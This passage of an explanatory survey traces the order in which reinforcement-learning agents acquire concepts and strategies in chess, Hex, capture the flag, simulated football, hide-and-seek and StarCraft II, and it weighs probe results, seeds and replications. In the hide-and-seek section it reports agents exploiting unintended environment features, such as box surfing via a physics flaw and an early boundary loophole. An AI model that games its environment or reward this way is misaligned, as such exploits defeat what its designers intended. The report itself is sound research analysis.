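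A better test of the search-depth explanation would be to give an early version much more time per move. If shallow search limits its positional play, the extra time should help it more in quiet openings than in sharp ones.

### Representation and use in Hex

In Hex, Lovering and colleagues compared what the network represents with what the agent does. They studied nine concepts that players learn from books, on a 9 × 9 board. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

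A concept's onset was the first checkpoint at which a score rose 5 per cent above its starting level. The agent improved at using most concepts in play before probes could read them better from the network. Both kinds of score levelled off near the end of training.

The agent's search can find a winning reply by calculation before the network represents bridges in general. The concept can be read from the network only later, as the network learns to imitate the search. The test boards probably favoured search, because the agent had to respond to an immediate threat and the right reply won the game. The same order might not hold for a concept that helps only 30 moves later.

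Lovering and colleagues also found that the agent began to do better on the concept tests before its network showed signs of learning the layout of the board. They had expected that the agent might have to learn the layout first, since the network's input is a plain list of cells that doesn't indicate which ones are neighbours. To see when the network learned this, they compared the first-layer weights for each pair of cells and checked whether neighbours had similar weights. This similarity began to improve about halfway through training.

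The Hex study concluded that the agent learned concepts of differing complexity in parallel, with no obvious order. Despite the apparent contrast with the chess result, the probes in the two games agree fairly well, since many chess concepts also became readable at around the same time. The clearest sequence in chess came from the value weights, which the Hex study did not measure. The nine Hex concepts are also more alike than material and king safety are, since nearly all of them are local patterns that help to connect pieces. With only 21 checkpoints, small differences in when the concepts appeared would have been hard to see.

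The main results come from one trained agent. The study's three seeds varied the probes and test boards, not the training. Lovering and colleagues found similar patterns in three networks of other sizes, which is some reassurance. They did not check whether the agent failed on the same boards as the probe, so they could not establish that the agent plays well because of the representation the probe finds.

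One of the concepts, the dead cell, never fully showed up in the agent's play. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, so filling it wastes a move. At the end of training, the agent still filled dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. It gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one, so wasting a move when it is already winning doesn't reduce its reward. An agent can therefore become very strong without acquiring a concept that human players find useful, if using that concept doesn't increase its reward.

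### Probing language models during training

Much of the later work on chess networks traces concepts through the layers of a finished network rather than through training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (October 2026) examines several checkpoints, but in language models that learn a board game by reinforcement learning. Linear probes were used to predict the strategic situation from the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nonlinear probes scored slightly higher, with 0.75 before and 0.73 after.

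Reinforcement learning therefore didn't make this concept easier to read with probes. The model may have learned some of what the probes found during its earlier training on text, in which case the reinforcement learning checkpoints don't show when the concept first appeared.

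## Capture the flag: what agents know and do as training proceeds

AlphaZero sees the whole chessboard and has no teammates. In many team video games, a player sees only what is in front of it, so an agent must also keep track of what is out of sight and what its teammates are doing. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on such a game and measured what the networks represented and how the agents behaved at different points in training.

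### The game and the training

The agents play capture the flag in a modified version of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it and scores by carrying it to their own team's flag while that flag is at its base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying.

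Fifteen times a second, each agent receives an 84 × 84 pixel image and picks one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. It can't send messages to its teammate. Its network has two recurrent parts, which carry information from one moment to the next. One updates at every step and the other once every several steps. The researchers hoped this would encourage longer-term behaviour and the use of memory.

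Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games each, with teammates and opponents of similar skill drawn from the same population. A game lasts 4,500 steps, and agents that received a reward only for the final result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. They fixed which events were good and which were bad, but the size of each reward started out random.

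Population-based training then adjusted these sizes. From time to time, the system compared two agents and estimated which would win. If the estimated gap between them was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, internal rewards and training settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards, and the copying spread the rewards that led to wins.

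### The order of game knowledge

To find out what the agents knew, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag. They asked each question about five moments, from the recent past to the near future, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on the recurrent network's activations, using 4.5 million game situations.

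A probe's score is how often it gives a higher value to a random situation where the answer is yes than to a random one where the answer is no. Guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect probe scores 100. When the question was whether both flags had been dropped and were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91 per cent on the trained agent and 70 per cent on a baseline agent trained by ordinary self-play with fixed rewards.

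The agent learned about its own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. It learned about tagging and its teammate's situation later.

The rules and the maps probably explain the first part of this order. An agent starts every game in its own base and returns there whenever an opponent tags it, so it sees that room more than any other. It can't pick up the opponent's flag without first reaching the opponent's base. Agents learn about the teammate late even though it is present from the start of the first game, perhaps because knowing where it is hardly helps them win at first. Teammates have similar skill, so a beginner's partner moves almost at random.

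The order is less precise than the one for AlphaZero's value weights. Jaderberg and colleagues count a feature as known when a probe can predict it with "sufficient accuracy", but they give no threshold, and they describe the sequence in words rather than listing when each feature became known. A supplementary chart shows the accuracy for all 40 questions after different numbers of games, which would allow a stricter comparison. The test situations may also have changed during training. McGrath and colleagues used the same human chess games at every checkpoint. If the capture-the-flag probes used each checkpoint's own games instead, an early agent that rarely reached the opponent's base would have supplied few examples of being there.

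Besides its recurrent parts, the network has an external memory that stores information during a game, and what the agent retrieved from this memory also changed over training. By the end, the agent mostly recalled what it had stored at the entrances to the two bases, which presumably helped it find its way around an unfamiliar map.

### From many neurons to one

After 45,000 training games, information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread across many of the agent's neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active if and only if the teammate had the flag.

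To find such neurons, the researchers recorded 100 games against scripted bots. For each feature, they searched for the neuron whose activation, compared with a fixed cut-off, best predicted that feature. They counted a neuron as distinctly selective if it was right more than 97 per cent of the time. The fully trained agent had four such neurons, while the self-play baseline had two.

A rare situation could pass this test too easily. If a teammate held the flag only 2 per cent of the time, a neuron that never responded would be right 98 per cent of the time. That is unlikely to explain the result, because these agents carry flags often. In a tournament, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans, so they must have averaged at least 16 captures per five-minute game.

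The same knowledge therefore appears at two different times in training, depending on whether researchers use a probe that reads many neurons or search for a single neuron that encodes it. By the later time, when the single neuron appears, the agent may only have found a more compact way to represent what it already knew about its teammate.

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an article on DeepMind's website, plots the agents' Elo rating against games played. The table shows this curve alongside the findings from the preprint.

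| Games played | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | Many neurons together represent that the teammate has the flag |
| About 100,000 | The rating passes that of average human players |
| About 180,000 | The rating passes that of strong human players |
| About 200,000 | A single neuron represents that the teammate has the flag |
| 450,000 | Training ends |

The agents had surpassed strong human players before the single neuron appeared, so they can't have needed it to reach that level.

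### Habits gained and dropped

Jaderberg and colleagues wanted to measure behaviour without deciding in advance what to look for. They had pairs of agents play 1,000 games against a pair of scripted bots, and repeated this for several kinds of agent. They cut the games into two-second clips and described each moment of a clip by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see an opponent. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a standard statistical method sorted the results into 32 clusters. The researchers could interpret many clusters as familiar tactics, and they counted how often each one occurred at different points in training.

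The agents discovered early in training that they could camp in the opponent's base and wait for the flag to reappear. About midway through, they very often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later mostly stopped doing this. They defended their home base most often towards the end.

The opponents in these tests were always the same bots, so the changes must have come from the agents. The 2019 article attributes the decline of following to agents learning to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This makes sense, since a player who trails behind the flag carrier isn't defending the base or waiting for the next flag. But neither account describes testing this explanation, for example by forcing agents from late in training to follow their teammates and seeing whether they win less.

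Home-base defence was most common late in training, but it may have begun early. The preprint describes it as resurging at the end, so it must have been more common earlier, before declining. For behaviours that come and go, the whole curve is more informative than the onset. Jaderberg and colleagues drew detailed curves for only three of the 32 clusters, presumably the clearest examples, so the others may have changed less.

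The network's design also affected which tactics appeared. The researchers saw base camping, which appears early in training, only in agents with the two-timescale network. In a test where two copies of an agent had to fetch flags without opponents, the full agents scored 37 flags per match, while otherwise similar agents without the two timescales scored 23.

The researchers also compared the agents' behaviour with that of human players, using the frequencies of the 32 clusters. The agents were most similar to people after 200,000 games, soon after their rating passed that of strong players. They then kept improving but became less like people.

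### Did the rewards set the order?

The agents' internal rewards changed during training in much the same order as their knowledge. Early on, the reward for picking up the opponent's flag was large. Later, it shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled. The agents also learned about flags before they learned about tagging, and they defended their home base more as the penalty for captures grew.

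The agents may have learned to defend because the penalty grew, or the penalty may have grown because agents that could already attack well won more games if their reward also favoured defence. Either way, agents were trained to maximise a different reward at 400,000 games than at 50,000.

Chance also affects how the rewards change. A 20 per cent increase has to occur four times to double a reward (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), and each copied reward has only a 5 per cent chance of changing. A reward can also jump when an agent copies another whose rewards started at different values. In a repeat of the experiment, the penalty for captures might therefore grow much earlier or later, and home-base defence might shift in the same direction.

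Jaderberg and colleagues also trained two versions of the agent with fixed rewards, one through self-play and one in a population. Both used Quake's standard points, which give 6 for capturing a flag, 1 for picking one up and nothing for preventing a capture as such. If the population version also learned about flags before tagging, and also took up and then dropped teammate following, changing rewards could not explain these patterns. But the researchers used the fixed-reward versions mainly to compare playing strength, and they describe the order in which knowledge appeared only for the full agent.

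### Why 30 agents are not 30 runs

The 30 agents in this experiment copied one another's networks. An agent that copied another inherited everything its source had learned, along with the order in which the source had learned it. Even if all 30 agents learned about flags before teammates, that would be weaker evidence for the order than the same result from 30 agents trained separately. The 2019 article includes a family tree of the copies.

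Lines of descent can die out, but no new ones can begin, because no agent restarts from random parameters. Suppose all 30 agents at the end of training descended from one agent at 100,000 games. Whatever that ancestor had already learned would be present in all 30, but it would count as only one observation. Training with and against each other would also make the agents' habits similar.

Copying also complicates the history of a single agent. If agent 7 copies agent 12's network, agent 7's knowledge and habits can change between one game and the next without any learning. To trace how a skill developed, researchers would need to follow agent 7's history back to the copy, then agent 12's history before it.

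Properly testing consistency would require retraining the whole population with new seeds, which the preprint does not report doing. It describes two series of experiments, one on indoor mazes and one on outdoor landscapes, but doesn't compare the order of learning between them. The evidence for the order in which agents gained knowledge, the single neuron, and the rise and fall of teammate following therefore comes from effectively one training history in each case.

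### Simulated football

Teamwork also seems to come late in simulated football. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained a population of players with very simple bodies. The players moved at random at first, then chased the ball, and finally showed signs of cooperation. According to the paper's project page, a player at 5 billion steps always tried to dribble by itself, wherever its teammate was. Later in training, it tried to pass.

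Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, replaced the simple bodies with humanoid ones that have 56 controllable joint movements. They divided training into three stages:

1. A network learned to move like a person by imitating about an hour and three-quarters of motion-capture recordings of footballers.
2. Separate agents practised four drills, which were following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking the ball to a target.
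3. A population of 16 agents played two-a-side football for 80 billion steps, with a penalty for moving in ways that were unlike all of the drills.

The researchers therefore decided that the agents would learn to run, then to dribble, then to play as a team. Only the order within the third stage can be evidence of what the agents would learn first on their own.

For the first 1.5 billion steps of that stage, or about 24 hours, the players became faster, learned to get up after a fall and won the ball more often, but both teammates often crowded around it. After that, one player usually went for the ball while the other moved into space.

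Liu and colleagues measure this division of labour as

D = 1 − (share of time both teammates are within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time at least one is)

If at least one teammate is near the ball half the time and both are near it a tenth of the time, D is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. During training, D first fell and then rose above 0.85. Anyone using a low threshold for D to date the start of teamwork could therefore place it at the very beginning of training, when the players stayed apart only because they could hardly run.

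Other measures are less open to this problem. To see what the players reacted to, the researchers moved one object to a random place on the pitch and calculated how much a player's action probabilities changed. They also set up situations where a pass should help, with the receiver on the left or right wing, and scored whether the first forward kick went towards the receiver's side. A player that ignored its teammate would score about 0.5.

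| Measure | Early in the third stage | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times as large | Less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball compared with either opponent | 700 times as large | Less than 10 times |
| Score for kicking towards the receiver's side | Below 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of passes that travel more than 10 metres | Less than 20% after one day | About 40% |

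The players clearly came to take more account of each other, although a score of 0.6 is not far above 0.5. In both football and capture the flag, agents learned to handle the ball or flag before they paid much attention to their teammates. Cooperation may not be worth learning until an agent has a competent partner. But both projects also came from DeepMind and shared a method, using population-based training to adjust the rewards.

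The football rewards favoured the individual skills too. Players earned rewards for scoring goals and for moving the ball quickly towards the opponents' goal, and the player nearest the ball on each team also earned one for running towards it. The reward for running to the ball may have encouraged teammates to compete for it. Players earned no direct reward for passing, so they had to discover its value through goals. In a variant, the researchers added rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out. The team played slightly worse with these rewards, and the researchers do not report whether teamwork appeared sooner.

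Unlike the capture-the-flag study, Liu and colleagues' study repeated the full football stage. It trained three separate populations, each with its own starting parameters and drills, though all three used the same network for basic movement. All three reached a similarly high standard. But the behaviour curves come from the best three players in a single population, and the error bars measure variation between matches, so the curves can't show whether the other two populations also changed from ball chasing to teamwork at around 1.5 billion steps.

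When Liu and colleagues trained three more populations without the drills, the players in two of them never learned to run and rolled across the pitch instead. In the third, they ran but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. All three populations trained with the drills learned to play well on their feet, so at least part of the consistency between runs came from the training the researchers designed.

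## Hide-and-seek: six phases of strategy and counter-strategy

In capture the flag, the agents' rewards changed during training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the opponents. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues kept the reward the same throughout training. Their agents went through six phases, and most of the new strategies countered something the other team had just learned.

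### The game and the training

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with fixed walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The layout, team sizes and starting positions vary from game to game. Agents can move, turn, drag objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers can't pull apart a fort made of locked boxes.

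A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 40 per cent are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. After that, each team earns its +1 or −1 at every step, depending on whether a seeker can see any hider. OpenAI, which ran the study, also says in its own account that agents receive a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

Each agent acts on what it remembers and what it can see in front of it. The agents learn by self-play with PPO, the general-purpose algorithm that Hafner also used in Crafter, and all share one set of network parameters. The value function, which is used only in training, also receives information about objects and agents that are out of sight, so it can predict rewards more accurately.

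### The six phases

| Phase | New behaviour | Episodes since the start | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the beginning | Little purposeful use of objects |
| 2. Forts | Hiders shut themselves in with boxes | About 25 million | Boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers climb into the forts | About 100 million | Ramps moved after preparation |
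| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders put the ramps out of use | About 110 million | Ramps locked during preparation |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride boxes to the forts | About 380 million | Boxes moved after preparation |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock every box first | After box surfing | More boxes locked during preparation |

Hiders that only run away are often seen, so they gain from anything that blocks the seekers' view. They learn to push boxes together, or against existing walls, and lock them in place. Chasing doesn't work against a closed fort, so the seekers eventually learn to drag a ramp to it, run up and jump in. The hiders then start moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they build the fort.

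The seekers then learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end before this phase. The strategy worked because an agent can move itself even when it isn't on the ground, and any box it is holding moves with it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort. According to OpenAI, the researchers had not known that the environment supported some of these strategies, so they can't have designed the whole sequence into the game.

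The gaps between the phases vary widely. The seekers took about 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps to get into the hiders' forts, while the hiders took only about 10 million to learn to counter this. The hiders could already drag and lock boxes by then, and only had to do the same with ramps. A seeker gains nothing from a ramp until it happens to move it to the right wall, point it the right way and run up it.

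In an experiment on training scale, Baker and colleagues found that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, about 20 per cent more than the 110 million implied by the table. This took 31.7 billion time steps and 34 hours. The table's rounded figures seem to mark when each strategy first appeared, while 132.3 million may be when ramp defence was well established. On either figure, ramp defence appears in roughly the first third of the training needed to reach box surfing.

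### Why the reward misses the phases

The reward is a poor guide to the phases because one team's progress can cancel out the other's. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to defend against box surfing. Baker and colleagues suggest this was because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock all the boxes.

They therefore recorded the furthest that any box and any ramp moved, and how many of each the agents locked, both in the preparation phase and over the whole game. Splitting the game this way helps show which team is responsible, because only hiders can move during preparation. For example, if ramps start to move a lot after preparation, the seekers have probably learned to use them, and if hiders start to lock ramps during preparation, they have learned to stop seekers from using them.

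These measures depend on knowing what to look for. OpenAI points out that the total distance an object moves doesn't show where the agents were taking it, and that good measures will become harder to design as environments grow. A strategy that didn't change how boxes and ramps moved, such as a better way for two seekers to divide up the search, would not appear as a phase. The six phases are therefore the changes in object use that the researchers could recognise, and there may have been others.

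### How much of the order the game forces

Hiders can lock a ramp in their first game, but until seekers climb ramps, locking one gains them nothing and takes time they could spend hiding. Training therefore doesn't reinforce it, so hiders are unlikely to learn ramp defence before seekers learn to use ramps. Likewise, we wouldn't expect hiders to learn surf defence before seekers learn box surfing.

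The early strategies in hide-and-seek mainly make the later ones worth learning, whereas the hard prerequisites in Crafter make later achievements possible. An autocurriculum can cause an order of learning in this way because the opponent's latest strategy determines which new skills will increase an agent's reward, and the agent's response then changes which skills will increase the opponent's.

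The other steps in the sequence depend less strictly on the ones before them. Even before hiders build forts, a ramp could sometimes give seekers a short cut over a fixed wall. Box surfing could in principle come before ramp defence, because a seeker in phase three already has everything it needs to surf into the fort. Moving the ramp is easier, though, so surfing becomes worth the trouble once hiders lock the ramps.

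Agreement between runs on the order of the phases is therefore informative only for these looser links. The game allows more variation in whether and when a phase appears, and in how a team counters its opponent's strategy.

OpenAI describes a comparison that suggests competition matters. The researchers put agents in the same kind of environment but rewarded them for reaching states they had seldom visited. These agents moved objects around with no apparent aim, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Boxes and ramps alone are therefore not enough to produce the sequence.

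A more direct test would be to freeze the seekers just before they discover ramps and keep training the hiders. If the argument is right, the hiders should never learn to lock the ramps away. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) made broadly similar interventions in a different hiding game. It retrained agents from scratch after changing one condition, such as the hider's speed or the seeker's predictability, to find out which strategies and internal representations each condition produced.

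### Agreement between the three runs

Baker and colleagues plot each of their three runs as a separate line around the average and mark a single set of six phases over all of them. This implies that the runs went through the phases in the same order and with at least roughly similar timing. But the paper doesn't list when each run entered each phase, so it's unclear how much the timing differed. The episode counts in the text are round numbers for the experiment as a whole.

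Three runs are also weak evidence that the phases appear reliably. Even if each run had only a 70 per cent chance of reaching the final phase, all three would reach it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

### What changes the sequence

Baker and colleagues varied how much of the environment changed between games, including the team sizes, the shapes of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls. The agents went through six phases with full randomisation, but only four or two in more uniform environments. Sometimes the hiders settled on a less sophisticated strategy, such as running away while holding a box as a shield. When every game is much the same, a simple strategy may be good enough that the hiders have no reason to learn to build forts, and without forts the seekers have no reason to learn to use ramps.

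**Batch size.** The batch is the amount of experience used for each update of the network. Baker and colleagues count it in chunks of ten time steps, and their default was 64,000 chunks. Halving it to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence, though training took more wall-clock time. They report that training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. OpenAI says more cautiously that these runs did not reach ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", so they might have done so with more training. Small batches may do worse because successes with a ramp are rare at first, and a small batch contains too few of them to distinguish from noise.

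When Baker and colleagues limited the value function to what the agent itself could see, the agents learned to use ramps but not to defend against them. The rules were the same and the hiders still needed a defence, so an opponent's strategy can make a skill worth learning even when agents fail to learn it. The value function had no information about a ramp hidden behind a wall, so it couldn't easily learn that moving the ramp during preparation made the rest of the game safer.

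The researchers also used a smaller environment, the quadrant map, which has a single room in one corner with one or two doors. The hiders learn to block the doors with boxes, the seekers learn to climb over the walls with a ramp, and the hiders then learn to take the ramp into the room with them, which is the fourth and last phase. The phases come in the same order as in the full game, but the defence against ramps is different, since the hiders in the full game leave the ramps at the edge of the play area.

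In one variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They learned to trap the seekers instead of building a fort around the food, like the one they build around themselves in ordinary hide-and-seek.

**Early versions without boundaries.** *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the first versions of the environment had no boundaries. The hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall, then ran backwards away from the seekers forever, holding the wall between them. This strategy would have ended the sequence early, because a ramp can't help a seeker catch a hider that never stops running. The researchers closed the loophole, and the sequence of forts and ramps appeared afterwards. The order in the table above therefore comes from an environment that people had already adjusted after watching what agents did in it.

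All these differences are between environments or training methods. As far as the published results show, runs with different seeds in the same environment produced the same strategies, but a strategy that appears in one run out of ten could easily be absent from three runs.

### Replications

Later studies have reproduced the first four phases several times. The reinforcement learning studies described here used new code or new settings, but they are not fully independent because each shares an author with the original paper.

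The closest replication is *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which built a new system for large-scale training because OpenAI had never released its own. It used the same environment settings, network and PPO settings as the original. The agents went through chasing, forts, ramp use and ramp defence in that order, and reached them up to five times faster in wall-clock time. They also needed fewer episodes, which Mei and colleagues attribute partly to the system training on more up-to-date experience. So even with the same algorithm and settings, the number of episodes before a phase depends on how the training system is built. *SRL* doesn't report box surfing or surf defence, so the evidence for the last two phases still comes mainly from the original three runs.

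Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the play area without making the games longer, so the hiders had to search a larger area for boxes and ramps in the same preparation time. With the same computing resources, training took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. Doubling the resources halved that time in one configuration.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) changed where each game starts. In a quadrant map with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, the method saves situations from earlier games and starts 70 per cent of new games from them. It favours situations where the value estimates are changing quickly or where the two teams' estimates disagree. Many games therefore began with the hiders already inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and with the seeker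 close to a wall while it was learning to use the ramp.

The agents went through the same four phases but needed half as many samples as with ordinary self-play. We would expect this if the rivalry between the teams determines the order and the difficulty of exploration determines much of the timing. Starting next to a wall makes a seeker far more likely to discover by chance how to climb it, but gives hiders no reason to guard against ramps before that happens.

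Chen and colleagues also note that the equilibrium strategies of this small game are known and that their agents reached them in the fourth phase. The sequence ends there because neither side could gain from a new strategy. In the full game, ramp defence also looked like the final phase until the seekers found the flaw in the physics.

### Runs that never reach the later phases

The best evidence on reliability comes from *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022). They enlarged the quadrant map from 6 to 9 metres and doubled the game length to 160 time steps. They also trained at least eight seeds in each condition because they had noticed "substantial seed dependence". Their baseline placed the boxes and the ramp at random. In the other conditions, a second learning agent, the teacher, chose their positions.

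The teacher earned a reward for finding setups from which the players could still learn, and the researchers compared three ways to estimate how much the players could learn from a setup. Value error is the gap between the value function's prediction and the actual return. Value disagreement is the gap between two value functions that started with different random parameters. Policy disagreement is the gap between the player's policy and that of a second network trained to imitate it.

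| Placement of boxes and ramp | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher, policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher, value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher, value error | 100% | 100% |

All the runs learned to chase and to build barricades early on. With random placement, four runs in ten never reached ramp use, and fewer than half of the rest went on to ramp defence. Some of those that didn't may have discovered ramps too late to learn ramp defence before training ended. Kanitscheider and Edwards attribute the difficulty to the size of the map. Each new skill starts when an agent happens to move an object in a useful way, which is less likely in a larger space.

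In every condition, at least as many runs reached ramp use as ramp defence. This fits the forced order, but the way the researchers detected the phases makes it weaker evidence. They identified ramp use by a rise in how far the ramp moved over the game, and ramp defence by a rise in how far it moved during preparation. If the first measure includes the preparation phase, hiders that hid the ramp before any seeker had used it would have raised both measures at once.

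These results also change how we should read the original study, because with random placement on the larger map, a researcher who trained only one seed could have concluded that hide-and-seek produces two, three or four phases. The runs agree on the order of the phases, since the shorter sequences are the beginning of the longer ones. But whether the agents ever learned to use ramps, the most striking part of the sequence, depended on the seed.

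### Hide-and-seek with a language model

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a recent variant that doesn't use reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, plays both roles in a game with one hider and one seeker. The hider prepares the scene, then the seeker takes over. Both see the world only through generated first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each player reviews its own attempts and writes down lessons for the next round, but the model doesn't change.

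The hider built a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). Chi and colleagues compare these numbers with the 25 million and 100 million episodes of the original study but warn against treating them as a measure of relative efficiency. The language model had learned about shelters and ramps in its earlier training and only had to learn how to use them in this world, whereas the original agents started with random parameters.

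Forts also came before ramps here, even though the learner and the method of learning were completely different. This is weak evidence that the order comes from the game, because there is only one recorded run, and two events in a random order would match the original half the time. Chi and colleagues don't report a defence against ramps, so the run doesn't test the most strongly forced part of the sequence.

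### Do later phases bring more general skills?

It is tempting to treat the six phases as a scale of ability, on which an agent in phase six is more capable in general than one in phase two. Baker and colleagues tested this with five new tasks. Three of them mainly test memory and an understanding of objects:

- In object counting, the agent watches boxes move out of sight and has to predict how many went each way.
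- In Lock and Return, it has to find a box, lock it and go back to where it started.
- In Sequential Lock, it has to discover the right order in which to lock several boxes.

The other two test manipulation. In one, the agent has to move boxes to marked positions, and in the other, it has to build a shelter around a fixed object.

The researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first been trained only to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did modestly better on three tasks (Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and moving boxes to marked positions). They learned to build a shelter no faster than the explorers, despite having practised this for hundreds of millions of games. OpenAI suggests that the agents' skills are "entangled" with the situations in which they learned them, so the skills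 are hard to reuse without much further training.

Baker and colleagues then repeated the tests with agents from each of the six phases. Only the Lock and Return scores rose from one phase to the next, improving by about 20 per cent between phase one and phase six. If the phases formed a scale of general ability, the other scores should have risen too. Agents were best at object counting in phase one and later lost some of that ability. Perhaps keeping track of things that move out of sight matters more when the game is all chasing and running away than when the hiders sit in a locked fort. The manipulation scores neither rose nor fell consistently across the phases.

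An agent in a later phase is better at countering its opponents' earlier strategies because its training rewarded this. Its other abilities can improve, stay the same or decline, so researchers who measured the order of learning with tests of object counting or shelter building would not have found the six phases.

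## StarCraft II and Dota 2: strategy change in large competitive training runs

Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents with three seeds. Commercial strategy games need far more computation, and two of the largest projects each relied on one main training run, which lasted 44 days for AlphaStar (StarCraft II) and ten months for OpenAI Five (Dota 2). A single run can show one sequence of strategies that agents may go through, but not whether that sequence is necessary.

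In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each sees only what its own units can see. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. A player can attack early with a small force, called a rush, or spend the first minutes building an economy to support a larger army later.

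### The league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's training, in which twelve agents learned at the same time. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent, which stayed in the league as an opponent. By the end, the league contained almost 900 of these copies, called players in the paper.

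| Agent | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters and players it has forgotten how to beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older copies if it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
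| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After one copy in four, on average |

A main exploiter looks for a weakness in the current main agents, even if the strategy it finds would lose to all other opponents. The main agents later play against a frozen copy of the exploiter and have to fix the weakness. League exploiters do the same for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

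A reset returns an exploiter to the network from which all agents of its race started. That network had learned to imitate human play, first from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the starting networks played better than 84 per cent of ranked human players.

*TStarBot-X* (2020) re-implemented the league and found that one exploiter training period of the original length would take more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent and fell further behind as training went on. A main agent in such a league meets fewer serious counter-strategies, so it may develop different strategies, or the same ones in a different order, even though the algorithm is nominally the same.

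### A matchmaking example

Against past players, the league uses prioritised fictitious self-play, so an opponent's share of the games is proportional to *f*(*x*), where *x* is the agent's win rate against it. The usual weighting is

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The agent plays no games against a player it always beats, and a higher *p* concentrates its games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of about their own strength.

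Suppose an agent beats player 1 in 90 per cent of games, player 2 in 60 per cent and player 3 in 20 per cent.

| Weighting | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 − x | 7.7% | 30.8% | 61.5% |
| (1 − x)² | 1.2% | 19.8% | 79.0% |
| x(1 − x) | 18.4% | 49.0% | 32.7% |

With the second weighting, the agent plays most of its games against player 3. If it learns to beat player 3 in 90 per cent of games as well, the weights become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and it plays two-thirds of its games against player 2. If it then forgets how to beat player 1, it plays player 1 more often again. Because the agent practises most against whatever currently beats it, the rule influences the order in which it learns counter-strategies.

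### Forgetting and cycling

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this method in smaller experiments with one map, only Protoss agents and at most 10 billion steps. The table gives each method's Elo rating against a set of test agents. It also gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
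|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, with main exploiters added | 1,693 | Not given |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | Not given |

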